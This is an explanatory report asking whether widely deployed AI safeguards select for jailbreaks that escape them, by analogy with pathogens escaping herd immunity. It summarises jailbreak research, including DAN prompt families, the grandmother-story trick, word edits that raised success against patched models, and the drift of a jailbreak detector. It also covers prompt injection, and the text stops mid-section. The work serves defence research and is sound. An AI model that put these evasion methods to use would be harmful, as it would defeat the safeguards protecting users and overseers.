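# Do widely deployed AI defences select for jailbreaks that escape them? The herd-immunity analogy

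## What jailbreaks are and what it would mean for them to escape a shared defence

A jailbreak is an input that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models are mostly large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and people have looked for ways around the refusals since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Developers block the jailbreaks they learn of and new ones appear, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a "cat and mouse" game.

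Herd immunity occurs when so many people are immune to a pathogen that it struggles to spread, which partly protects those who aren't immune. Widespread immunity also gives an advantage to any variant it fails to stop. Barrat-Charlaix and Neher (2024), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity*, describe this cycle for viruses such as influenza, in which infections build up immunity, immunity favours variants that escape it, and each variant's growth advantage is temporary. A handful of AI defences now cover a very large number of conversations, and they may similarly favour jailbreaks that escape them.

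### Attacks

Suppose a newspaper puts a chatbot in its crossword app to give hints and tells it never to give away an answer. A player asks for seven across, and the chatbot refuses and offers a hint. The player then asks for a short story in which a grandmother finishes the same crossword, reading each answer aloud as she writes it in. If the story contains the answer to seven across, the player has jailbroken the chatbot by asking for the same thing in different words.

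The grandmother would work equally well for eight down or for tomorrow's puzzle, which makes her a toy version of a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, divide such a prompt into an exploit, the reusable text that gets past the safeguards, and a payload, the user's request. They believe most of the jailbreaks seen in circulation so far are universal, since a prompt that works for only one purpose is hardly worth sharing. How many requests count as "many" is a matter of convention. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests by the safety organisation FAR.AI, call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields of misuse.

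In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the AI system reads, such as a web page or a document. These instructions make the system act against the user's wishes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "indirect prompt injection" and attributes the weakness to the basic design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

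Both are types of adversarial input, meaning an input made to cause a model to fail. The classic examples are images with pixels altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a program that labels pictures gets the label wrong. Researchers could define exactly what counted as an attack on such a program and when it had worked. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks can't be defined this precisely, because an attacker may type anything and "harmful" has no formal definition.

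This matters for the attack success rate, which nearly every study reports and which is the share of attempts that get the forbidden result. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) count a reply as a success only if it answers the forbidden question, so a general description of the topic does not qualify. According to Rando and colleagues, many automated graders count any reply that is not a refusal as a success. Some developers report the share of attacks that succeed within ten tries, which is always at least as high as the share that succeed on the first. Rates from different studies are therefore a poor guide to whether jailbreaks have become more or less effective over the years.

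### Defences, and who shares them

Developers rely mainly on two defences. The first is safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. After the model has learned to write from a huge body of text, people rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Developers often add known jailbreaks at this stage so that the model learns to refuse those too. Safety training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the model has this defence, although someone who can alter the parameters can also remove it. The defence has gaps because the model can interpret far more kinds of text than its safety training covered. It can therefore fail to refuse a harmful request written in an unusual form, even when it can interpret the request.

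A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one that reads what the user sends and one that reads the main model's answer as it is produced. The input classifier can also catch prompts designed to fool the output classifier. Developers can make a classifier overly cautious on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the blocking threshold reaches nothing dangerous. As a result, ordinary users have some harmless requests refused.

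The same post shows how widely one defence can apply. Anthropic offers its model Claude Fable 5 through its own chat and coding products and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Users did not have to install anything, whereas a vaccine has to be given to each person individually. NIST notes that developers build many applications on a small number of underlying models, so a flaw in one model can affect all the applications that depend on it. A jailbreak that gets past a shared defence may likewise work wherever that defence was the main obstacle.

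Defences are mostly shared only within one company, though. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against four companies' models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If AI systems are a population with immunity, that immunity is uneven, with some groups well covered and others barely at all.

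### What selection would mean for prompts

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others *because of* the way they differ. These conditions can hold without genes. Jailbreaks would meet them if people edited prompts, kept most of the text when copying them, and copied some versions more than others because those versions worked.

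Variation and inheritance are easy to document. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and sorted them by textual similarity into 131 families. One of the largest descends from "DAN" (for "do anything now"), which tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. The family's first member appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. About a month later, altered copies were appearing on other forums and on Discord.

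It is harder to show that a jailbreak's success depends on which variant it is. Nine in ten of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average and reached two sources. Families with more than nine prompts lasted 208 days and reached seven. Shen and colleagues offer the plausible guess that people spread the prompts that work and drop the rest. But a prompt can also spread because it is already popular, which is not selection for its wording. JailbreakChat, a website of the period, ranked prompts by users' votes, so newcomers would see the favourites first.

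An experiment in the same study provides better evidence. By November 2023 OpenAI had evidently strengthened ChatGPT, and about 71% of the prompts tested now succeeded in less than a tenth of attempts. When the researchers changed one word in ten in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. So a small edit, which would be kept when the prompt is copied, can make a large difference against a defence in actual use. However, the researchers made these edits themselves, so we cannot tell from the result how often ordinary users find such changes or pass them on.

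Prompts differ from viruses in two ways that complicate the analogy. First, it isn't obvious what gets inherited. Timm and colleagues adapted their attacks from public sources instead of copying them, since they expected companies to have patched any exact prompt in wide circulation. They argue that the underlying mechanism carries over. If so, blocking a particular wording may do little to stop the technique. Second, mutations in a virus arise without regard to their use, whereas someone who edits a prompt is usually trying to improve it. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had refined jailbreaks for over 100 days, one of which shared 36 jailbreaks. Selection can act on deliberate edits as well as accidental ones, but selection among shared prompts explains less of the improvement when people do more of it in their own drafts before sharing.

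### Four claims

People who describe an arms race tend not to distinguish four claims: that attacks change over time, that they change because defences block the old ones, that they change faster because the defences are widespread, and that the new attacks do as much harm as the old. None of the first three claims implies the next, and the claim about harm needs its own evidence.

There is good evidence that attacks change over time. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month record of prompts from 2023 and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. But they built the detector afterwards from archived prompts, and no attacker had ever faced it, so it could not have caused the prompts to change.

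*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) concludes that OpenAI's bans drove the rewriting of the DAN family of jailbreaks. In its tests, version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200. It attributes the older versions' weakness to OpenAI, which had begun to ban the patterns they used. The conclusion may well be right, but the comparison lacks success rates from before the bans, and without those we can't tell an old prompt that OpenAI had blocked from one that never worked well. Jailbreaks can also change because new models come out, websites close, or users move elsewhere or want different things.

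The comparison with herd immunity adds the claim about speed. Even without the analogy, a single well-defended chatbot gives its attackers a reason to rewrite their prompts. The analogy implies that the share of systems carrying the defence also matters. When only a few systems carry it, an old jailbreak still works almost everywhere and a new one gains little, but once nearly all systems carry it, only the new one still works widely. To support this, a study would have to compare the same defence at different levels of use, not just record that attacks changed after it was introduced.

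A jailbreak's success rate is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks considers how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon bypass of June 2026 got through the safeguards, but when Anthropic tested several weaker models, all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic judged that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. A jailbreak's rating also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it. New jailbreaks could therefore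 succeed as often as the old ones but do less damage, or do much more as models become more capable.

### Three views, and a missing test

This report considers three competing views of how jailbreaks change. The first is that widely used defences act as a selective pressure, suppressing the prompts they cover and leaving room for those they don't. The second is that jailbreaks are not escalating. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations and found that users' attempts had not become more complex over time. The third is that serious attackers study a particular defence and search for an input that beats it, in which case no prompt has to circulate or compete with others.

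No study appears to have directly tested the epidemiological hypothesis that a defence shared by many systems gives an advantage to the attacks it misses. The nearest work uses the mathematics of epidemics to study how failures spread among AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks and exchange material with one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates a reproduction number, the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects, and finds very uneven spread. Of the agents infected early enough to pass the attack on, 43% infected no others, while the top fifth accounted for 62% of the onward infections. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) builds a model in which an agent that recovers gains no permanent immunity. Neither paper addresses the hypothesis, so the evidence on it has to come from studies designed to measure something else.

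## How immunity in a population favours pathogens that escape it

Epidemiologists can work out fairly exactly when immunity favours a new variant of a pathogen over the old one. They compare how many people a case of each variant infects.

### The herd-immunity threshold

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one case infects, and R0 is its value when nobody is immune. R0 depends not only on the pathogen but also on the make-up of the population and how people behave (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021, *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*). If R0 is 3, one case leads to three more, those three to nine and those nine to 27, while nearly everyone is still susceptible.

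Immunity slows this growth because some of the contacts that would have passed on the infection now lead nowhere. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects on average

R0 × (1 − p)

other people. This is the effective reproduction number. Cases increase while it is above 1 and decrease once it is below 1. It equals 1 when p = 1 − 1/R0, which is the herd-immunity threshold. With an R0 of 2, half the population has to be immune. With an R0 of 3, roughly that of early Covid-19, the threshold is 67%. For measles, whose R0 is usually put at 10 to 18, it is 90% to 94%.

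An epidemic continues past the herd-immunity threshold because people who are already infected keep infecting others for a while. With an R0 of 2 and no change in behaviour, about 80% of the population catches the disease before the epidemic ends, though the threshold is 50%.

People don't mix evenly either. Those with the most contacts tend to catch a disease early, and their immunity then blocks more transmission than the average person's would. Vegvari and colleagues cite a simple model of Covid-19 in which differences in age and social contact lowered the threshold to 43%, almost a third less than with even mixing. Another estimate, based on more extreme differences, was as low as 20% in some populations. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how the threshold works than for setting a target for a real country.

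### When a variant overtakes the resident strain

Now suppose a variant appears alongside the strain already in circulation, the resident. In a population without immunity, the variant has reproduction number Rv and the resident has Rr. A share p of people is fully immune to the resident. This immunity may also protect against the variant, and the cross-protection c measures how well. If c is 0, it gives no protection against the variant, and if c is 1, it works as well against the variant as against the resident.

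Each case of the resident then infects Rr(1 − p) people. Each case of the variant infects Rv(1 − cp), because immunity blocks only a fraction c of the variant's contacts with immune people. The variant therefore outgrows the resident if

Rv(1 − cp) > Rr(1 − p).

If the variant is the weaker spreader without immunity, we can solve this for p:

p > (Rr − Rv) / (Rr − cRv).

Suppose the resident has a reproduction number of 3, the variant has one of 2.4, and cross-protection is 0.3. When nobody is immune, the resident outcompetes the variant, which stays rare or disappears. The variant gains the advantage once the immune fraction p passes 0.6/2.28, or about 0.26. When 70% of people are immune, each case of the resident infects 0.9 others, so the resident dies out, while each case of the variant infects about 1.9, so it spreads. More immunity of the same kind won't stop the variant, because its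 reproduction number would still be about 1.7 if everyone were immune to the resident.

Day, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogen evolution during vaccination campaigns*, make the same comparison with growth rates. They write the variant's advantage as

s = (1 − p)ΔrN + pΔrP,

where ΔrN is the difference between the variant's growth rate and the resident's among people without immunity, and ΔrP is the difference among people with it. The higher p is, the more the second difference counts. A variant that does worse than the resident without immunity and better with it is a "specialist" in their terms, and needs p to pass a critical value, as in the example above. A "generalist" does better in both groups and takes over whatever the level of immunity.

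When a new variant spreads after a vaccination campaign, the timing alone is weak evidence that the campaign favoured it. The Delta variant of the Covid-19 virus rose in countries with very low vaccination as well as in countries with fairly high vaccination. Day and colleagues conclude that it was a generalist and would have become dominant even without vaccines.

Even a variant that outgrows the resident needs a reproduction number above 1 to spread. Otherwise it still dies out, only more slowly than the resident. The table keeps the resident at 3 and changes the variant.

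| Variant's reproduction number without immunity | Cross-protection | Immune share at which it overtakes | Reproduction number of both strains at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 26% | 2.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.3 | Any above zero | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 68% | 0.95 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 71% | 0.86 |

A variant that spreads as well as the resident strain benefits from even slight immunity. A variant that spreads much worse, or against which the old immunity still works well, overtakes the resident only when both strains are already dying out, so it causes no epidemic even though it partly escapes the immunity. The Beta and Gamma variants of the Covid-19 virus may show that a variant can partly escape immunity without taking over. Vaccines protected less well against both, but neither had become dominant when Day and colleagues wrote.

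The calculation holds for one moment only. As the variant spreads, people become immune to it too and its advantage shrinks.

### Where the winning variant comes from

In influenza, the variant arises in small steps, as mutations build up in the surface proteins that antibodies recognise. Immunity to last year's virus therefore works slightly less well against this year's. This antigenic drift is why manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. Vaccination isn't the main cause of drift. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, note that influenza changes in this way even without vaccination, and infection also leaves people immune.

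In the model that Yan, Neher and Shraiman (2019) present in *Phylodynamic theory of persistence, extinction and speciation of rapidly adapting pathogens*, a virus can keep drifting as a single population only if the virus population is large and immunity to one variant also hinders fairly distant relatives. Even then, the virus eventually dies out or splits into two strains so different that immunity to one no longer hinders the other.

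The pneumococcus, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, is a different case because its variants existed before the vaccine. This bacterium lives harmlessly in the noses and throats of many young children and occasionally invades the blood or the lining of the brain. Its sugar coat, the capsule, comes in about 100 types called serotypes. A vaccine that covered all of them would be impractical, so manufacturers pick those that most often cause serious disease. The first pneumococcal conjugate vaccine for children, PCV7, covered seven serotypes and reached the United States in 2000. It stopped many vaccinated children from carrying those serotypes, and disease then declined among unvaccinated adults too, through herd immunity.

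Serotypes outside the vaccine became more common as the seven it covered declined, a process known as serotype replacement. Scott, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Valent Protein Hybrid Pneumococcal Vaccines*, give serotype 19A as the most prominent example. Its yearly incidence rose from 2.5 to 7.8 cases per 100,000 people between 2000 and 2004. The next vaccine, PCV13, added 19A and five other serotypes in 2010, and infections with another serotype, 35B, have since increased.

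The replacement looks more complete when one counts carriers than when one counts patients. Assad, La and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, tracked both in France from 2002 to 2023. Doctors swabbed more than 12,000 children under about two who had ear infections and found pneumococci in 62% of them. That share stayed fairly stable throughout the period, while the mix of serotypes changed almost completely. Over the same period, invasive disease in children under 18 fell by about 40%, from 4.8 to 2.86 cases per 100,000. The new serotypes were about as common as the old ones but, on the whole, less likely to make a child seriously ill.

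Replacement also requires the old and new types to compete. After vaccination against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, the targeted types became rarer and the others did not become more common, so total infections fell. Day and colleagues place the pneumococcus and the papillomavirus at the two ends of a range, with several other pathogens in between.

Kennedy and Read don't count serotype replacement as resistance, because the vaccine still works against every type it was meant to target. They liken the untargeted types that spread to the gut infections that can follow a course of antibiotics for something else. The distinction is fair, and it affects the remedy, because a vaccine that works but covers too few types has a different problem from one that no longer works after its target has changed.

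Pneumococci can blur the distinction by swapping capsules, which biologists call capsule switching. They take up DNA from their surroundings, and Mostowy and Holt (2018), in *Diversity-Generating Machines*, explain why capsule genes are particularly suited to this kind of exchange. The genes that determine the type of sugar sit together in the middle of a stretch of DNA, between genes that are much the same in every strain. A bacterium can therefore exchange the whole block at once and acquire another strain's capsule. A strain that the vaccine used to cover can then carry on, otherwise almost unchanged, with a capsule that the vaccine doesn't cover.

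Assad and colleagues tried to measure how much of the French replacement happened within strains in this sense. They sequenced 2,401 pneumococcal genomes from four periods: before PCV7, during its use, and early and late in the use of PCV13. The genomes fell into 95 lineages, or groups of closely related bacteria. The researchers then calculated two hypothetical histories. In one, each lineage kept its original mix of vaccine and non-vaccine serotypes, so the overall mix could change only if some lineages became more common and others less common. In the other, each lineage stayed as common as in 2002–2003 while the serotypes within it changed.

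The real history looked much more like the one with stable lineages. The blend of the two that best fit the lineages' actual course put 82% of the weight on stable lineages and 18% on changing ones. The history with stable lineages also predicted fairly well which serotypes caused disease in 2022–2023 (a correlation of 0.82), while the other predicted them hardly at all (0.09). Neither history allowed a lineage to acquire a serotype it had not carried at the start, so the 82% measures resemblance and does not count individual events.

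In the lineage GPSC10, for example, serotypes 19A and 19F dominated before vaccination. The lineage expanded under PCV7 as its 19A members multiplied, then shrank quickly after PCV13 extended coverage to 19A. It later came back with serotype 24F, which neither vaccine covers, and became about as common as it had been at the start. Serotype 24F is now among the most frequent causes of invasive disease in several countries, and GPSC10 resists several antibiotics.

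The combination of GPSC10 and 24F already existed at low frequency before the vaccines were introduced, so the capsule switch was not a response to them. Assad and colleagues think most of the successful switches predate the vaccines too. *Recombination in Streptococcus pneumoniae Lineages Increase with Carriage Duration* (Chaguza, Andam and colleagues, 2016) had also described a population that contained potential escape variants when vaccination began. The vaccines mostly changed which existing variants did well.

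### Why escape is not inevitable

Immunity favours escape whenever escape is possible, but many vaccines have stayed effective for decades. Smallpox is extinct because no strain emerged that could pass between vaccinated people. Measles vaccines still work after half a century of widespread use. Drugs have a far worse record. Six years after penicillin came into use, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to it.

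Kennedy and Read attribute the contrast to two differences between vaccines and drugs. The first is that patients usually take a drug once they are ill, when the pathogen has multiplied into a huge, varied population that can spread to others. A vaccine prepares the body before exposure, so the pathogen seldom gets that far. In monkeys, measles vaccination reduced the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. Fewer copies mean fewer mutations, and a mutant with only partial resistance gains little if the immune system still clears it before it can infect someone else.

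The other difference is the number of targets. A drug often interferes with one step in the pathogen's chemistry, so a single mutation may be enough to escape it. A vaccine usually prompts antibodies against many parts of the pathogen. After a tetanus booster, researchers could detect about 100 distinct antibodies in one healthy person, and a different set in the next. If one copy of a pathogen in 100,000 had a mutation that escaped any given antibody, only one in 10²⁵ would escape five independent antibodies at once. Day and colleagues cite an estimate that measles would need at least five new mutations in one of its surface proteins to escape a normal mixture of antibodies. Because people's antibodies differ, a mutant that escapes one person's immunity may not escape a neighbour's.

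Vaccine failures cluster where one or both protections are missing, which supports the argument. Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on antibodies to a single site of nine amino acids, and any of several single mutations allows the virus to escape. The vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept birds from falling ill but not from catching and spreading the virus, which then evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. The newer whooping cough vaccines contain only a few of the bacterium's proteins and may not prevent transmission. After their introduction, bacteria that no longer made one of those proteins, pertactin, became more common in several countries at once. But Kennedy and Read fitted their explanation to cases that were already known, so these examples support it without testing it severely.

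The change that lets a pathogen escape immunity can also make it worse at something else. In the formula, this disadvantage is the gap between Rr and Rv. Whooping cough bacteria without pertactin appear to do better than the old type in vaccinated hosts and worse in unvaccinated ones. The Marek's disease variants also seem to do worse in unvaccinated chickens. Hepatitis B escape mutants occasionally appear in vaccinated people but have not become more common overall as vaccination has increased, so a mutant can escape one person's immunity and still fail to spread through a population.

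How much a change harms the pathogen depends on what has to change. An altered protein may stop working, but Mostowy and Holt argue that a different capsule is unlikely to be a major burden, because its sugars have no precise binding function that a small change would ruin. This helps explain why the pneumococcus has been so adaptable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other bacteria with capsules have not escaped. Maiden (2013), in *The impact of protein-conjugate polysaccharide vaccines*, reports that Britain's vaccine against group C meningococcus, another cause of meningitis, reduced carriage of the epidemic strain by around 80% in two years. Related strains had other capsules, yet none had replaced it ten years later. Perhaps the group C capsule was what made the strain spread so well, and switching would have made it less successful, but Maiden concluded that nobody knew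 why the pneumococcus behaved so differently.

A vaccine can still be beneficial after a pathogen evolves to escape it. The Marek's disease variants are close to the worst case, because they spread better from vaccinated chickens than from unvaccinated ones, but vaccination still left the poultry industry with less disease than before. Day and colleagues found no documented case in any pathogen where vaccine-driven evolution had increased the total amount of disease.

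### Why escape may come fastest at intermediate immunity

The formula for a variant's advantage assumes that the variant already exists. If it still has to arise by mutation, strong immunity increases the advantage of escape but also reduces the number of infections in which an escape mutant could appear. Grenfell and colleagues argued in 2004 that viruses should therefore adapt fastest when immunity is intermediate, though their argument concerned the virus population inside a single host. *A Mathematical Framework for Predicting Lifestyles of Viral Pathogens* (2020) summarises the range they proposed. A new pandemic influenza virus faces no effective immunity, so it gains no advantage from changing the parts that immunity targets. Ordinary influenza faces moderate immunity, and those parts change gradually. Measles faces overwhelming immunity and doesn't adapt to it.

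Nielsen, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of pathogen immune-escape*, with Grenfell among them, derived a similar curve for whole populations. In their simplest case everyone has had the infection or a vaccine, and this reduces the chance of catching it again by a fraction σ. If a mutant escapes this immunity completely, successful mutants appear at a rate proportional to

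σ × (1 − 1/(R0(1 − σ))).

The first factor is the probability that a new mutant establishes itself rather than dying out by chance in its first few infections. The second is the share of the population infected at any one time. When R0 is 2.5 and there is no immunity, 60% of people are infected, but a mutant has no advantage over the resident strain, so the product is zero. At the same R0, the infection can't sustain itself if σ is 0.6 or more, so no mutants arise and the product is again zero. The product peaks between these extremes, at a σ of about 0.37.

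The curve has a hump when immunity is leaky, meaning that everyone has partial protection. Nielsen and colleagues also modelled immunity that is perfect while it lasts and then vanishes. For any realistic duration, the hump disappeared and shorter-lived immunity led to faster escape. The middle of the scale is therefore not the most dangerous point for every pathogen.

Some experimental evidence supports a peak when the share of protected hosts varies, which is closer to the p of the earlier formulas. Chabas and colleagues exposed mixtures of resistant and susceptible bacteria to a virus, in work that Nielsen and colleagues describe as perhaps the clearest demonstration. Escape mutants were most likely to emerge when an intermediate share of the bacteria was resistant. They were less likely to emerge when the resistant bacteria did not all have the same resistance, much as Kennedy and Read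 would expect from the variety of human antibodies.

A vaccination campaign has to pass through this middle range as immunity rises, and it can stay there for a long time. In Massachusetts, whooping cough cases took 20 years of routine vaccination to fall a hundredfold. A well-protected region can also remain at risk if other regions are not protected. In simulations by Nielsen and colleagues, measures that suppressed transmission everywhere reduced the risk of a new escape variant to almost nothing. When only one region took the measures, the risk there rose again as immunity waned, because infections kept arriving from places where the pathogen was still common.

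### What the pattern requires

For shared AI defences to favour new jailbreaks as population immunity favours new variants, each of these biological conditions would need a counterpart:

- Variants pass from host to host in recognisable form, and some spread better than others because of how they differ.
- Hosts keep their immunity long enough for it to build up across the population.
- Immunity blocks transmission as well as illness, so it suppresses the resident strain and shields people who aren't immune.
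- Enough hosts share much the same immunity for a variant that escapes it to outgrow the resident.
- An escape variant either exists already or can still arise in the infections that remain.
- Cross-protection and the cost of escape are low enough that the variant's own reproduction number stays above 1.
- If the variant is to replace the old strain and not just join it, the two have to compete for the same hosts.

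## The view that deployed defences select for new jailbreaks

Someone who wants a jailbreak can usually copy one that somebody else has posted. If the developer has blocked it, they try others until one works, then recommend, edit and repost that one. Over many users, the prompts in circulation should increasingly be those that current defences miss, even if nobody has studied the defences. This argument assumes that people copy prompts that work more than prompts that fail, and that defences determine which prompts work. There is decent evidence for both assumptions, but it is much harder to show that they explain why particular jailbreaks spread and then declined.

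### The DAN prompts and OpenAI's response

The DAN prompt went through numbered versions. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* included four of them in the tests described earlier, trying each on 40 forbidden questions, asked five times each. Version 5.0 succeeded less than half the time, while versions 7.0 and 8.6 succeeded in 196 and 197 of 200 attempts, and version 9.0 in all 200. These totals understate the gap between version 5.0 and the later versions, because ten of the questions were about political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered whatever the prompt. On the other 30, version 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of 150 attempts.

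The paper's dates do little to confirm its conclusion that OpenAI's bans drove the rewriting. Versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 all have a creation date of 25 February 2023, and 9.0 followed on 6 March. Three versions are unlikely to have replaced one another in a day, so the shared date may be when someone uploaded them to JailbreakChat, the website where the researchers got their prompts. By the time of the tests, version 9.0 also had almost no advantage over 7.0, which succeeded in 98% of attempts.

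Shen and colleagues have better evidence that OpenAI changed which prompts worked. They ran the same prompts against three releases of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and measured how often each kind of prompt succeeded.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Prompts from the 11 largest families | Prompts from smaller families | Best prompt from the smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 100% |
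| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

In November the model still answered the forbidden questions about as often as before when nobody used a jailbreak, so it hadn't simply become stricter. When the researchers attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, the model refused to answer those too. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that reacts to the text of a jailbreak, whatever request comes with it. Such a safeguard favours any jailbreak with sufficiently different wording.

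Some such jailbreaks already existed. Three prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. They resemble pneumococci with serotype 24F, which existed before the vaccines and spread afterwards. Nobody knows whether the three prompts also spread, because the collection ended in December, less than two months after the new version came out.

Some people who shared jailbreaks on Discord also behaved as if publicity led to blocking, asking others to keep one family of prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. That family took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates with stronger security. Users may have been adding text to get past the updates, but it is not clear that this helped, since longer prompts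 did not succeed significantly more often in the tests (a correlation of 0.16).

The time a jailbreak prompt has spent online doesn't show how long it kept escaping the defences, because nobody has to take it down when it stops working. Five prompts succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. But the tests used the models' March versions, so they don't show whether the prompts still worked on later ones.

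### A ten-month record of jailbreaks

The best way to track jailbreaks over time would be to study the prompts users send, but companies keep those private. Piet and colleagues assembled a substitute, JailbreaksOverTime, which contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

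About 900 of the jailbreaks come from 3,219 prompts that Shen and colleagues had gathered, from which Piet and colleagues removed duplicates, mislabelled prompts and stories that would work for only one request. To simulate the other 3,000, the researchers recovered 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, which showed how many votes each prompt had at different times, and found 76 usable jailbreaks. They then drew ten a day, as if users had picked them. Half the simulated users were novices, who chose a prompt with a probability proportional to its total votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The other half were experienced users, who chose in proportion to how fast a prompt was gaining votes. Finally, the researchers attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

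As described earlier, a detector trained only on the first month went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to 5.5%. The researchers retrained a second detector every week on its own labels for that week's prompts, treating them all as correct. When both detectors were set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the fixed one missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels did no better.

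A detector can improve by training on its own labels if each week's jailbreaks are similar enough to the previous week's for it to label nearly all of them correctly. It then keeps learning from slightly newer examples. If a very different jailbreak appears, the detector labels it harmless and then learns the mistake. Because self-training worked, Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks change slowly.

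Self-training did much worse when the researchers made it harder for the detector to keep up. With one week of initial training instead of a month, and retraining once a month, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, almost the same as without retraining (95.5%). It also failed on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the record. Of those that got a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. The researchers' separate method for such cases replaces the request in a suspicious prompt with ten known harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them. It caught 51% and 79%, respectively.

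The slow change may partly result from how the researchers built the record. Votes accumulate, so a prompt that was popular in spring keeps much of its weight with the simulated novices in autumn. The record also excludes jailbreaks that take several messages. No attacker faced this detector, so jailbreaks might change much faster against a deployed one.

Even so, the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month when set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. In the previous section's epidemiological terms, cross-protection was high. This result is reassuring only if the detector does not affect which jailbreaks people share. If a company had deployed it, the few prompts it missed would have been the ones worth copying, and because they are universal, one would have been enough for any number of users.

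A newer approach models change as a series of jumps. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, assume that an attacker uses one method for a while and then switches. They test whether the latest prompts could have come from any method already on file, so a switch between two known methods doesn't count as new. Their two detectors detected 46% and 65% of unfamiliar sources. Adding either one to an existing safeguard caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would have succeeded. Because the model assumes the jumps, these results can't show whether real attackers change gradually or suddenly.

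Records with real dates are still scarce. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests its monitor on real jailbreaks, but inserts them into the stream at a point the researchers chose. It acknowledges that this does not test naturally occurring change.

### Whether people copy what works

The most direct evidence on copying comes from Tensor Trust, a game in which each player protects a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model. Other players try to rob the account by submitting text that makes the model reply "access granted". Players can read every attack on their own account and see whether it succeeded. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attacks recorded from June 2023 to February 2024 to find out what players did with the attacks they had received.

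When an attack beat a player, the player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with only 0.72% when the attack failed. The rate was 0.03% for attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but had never reached the player.

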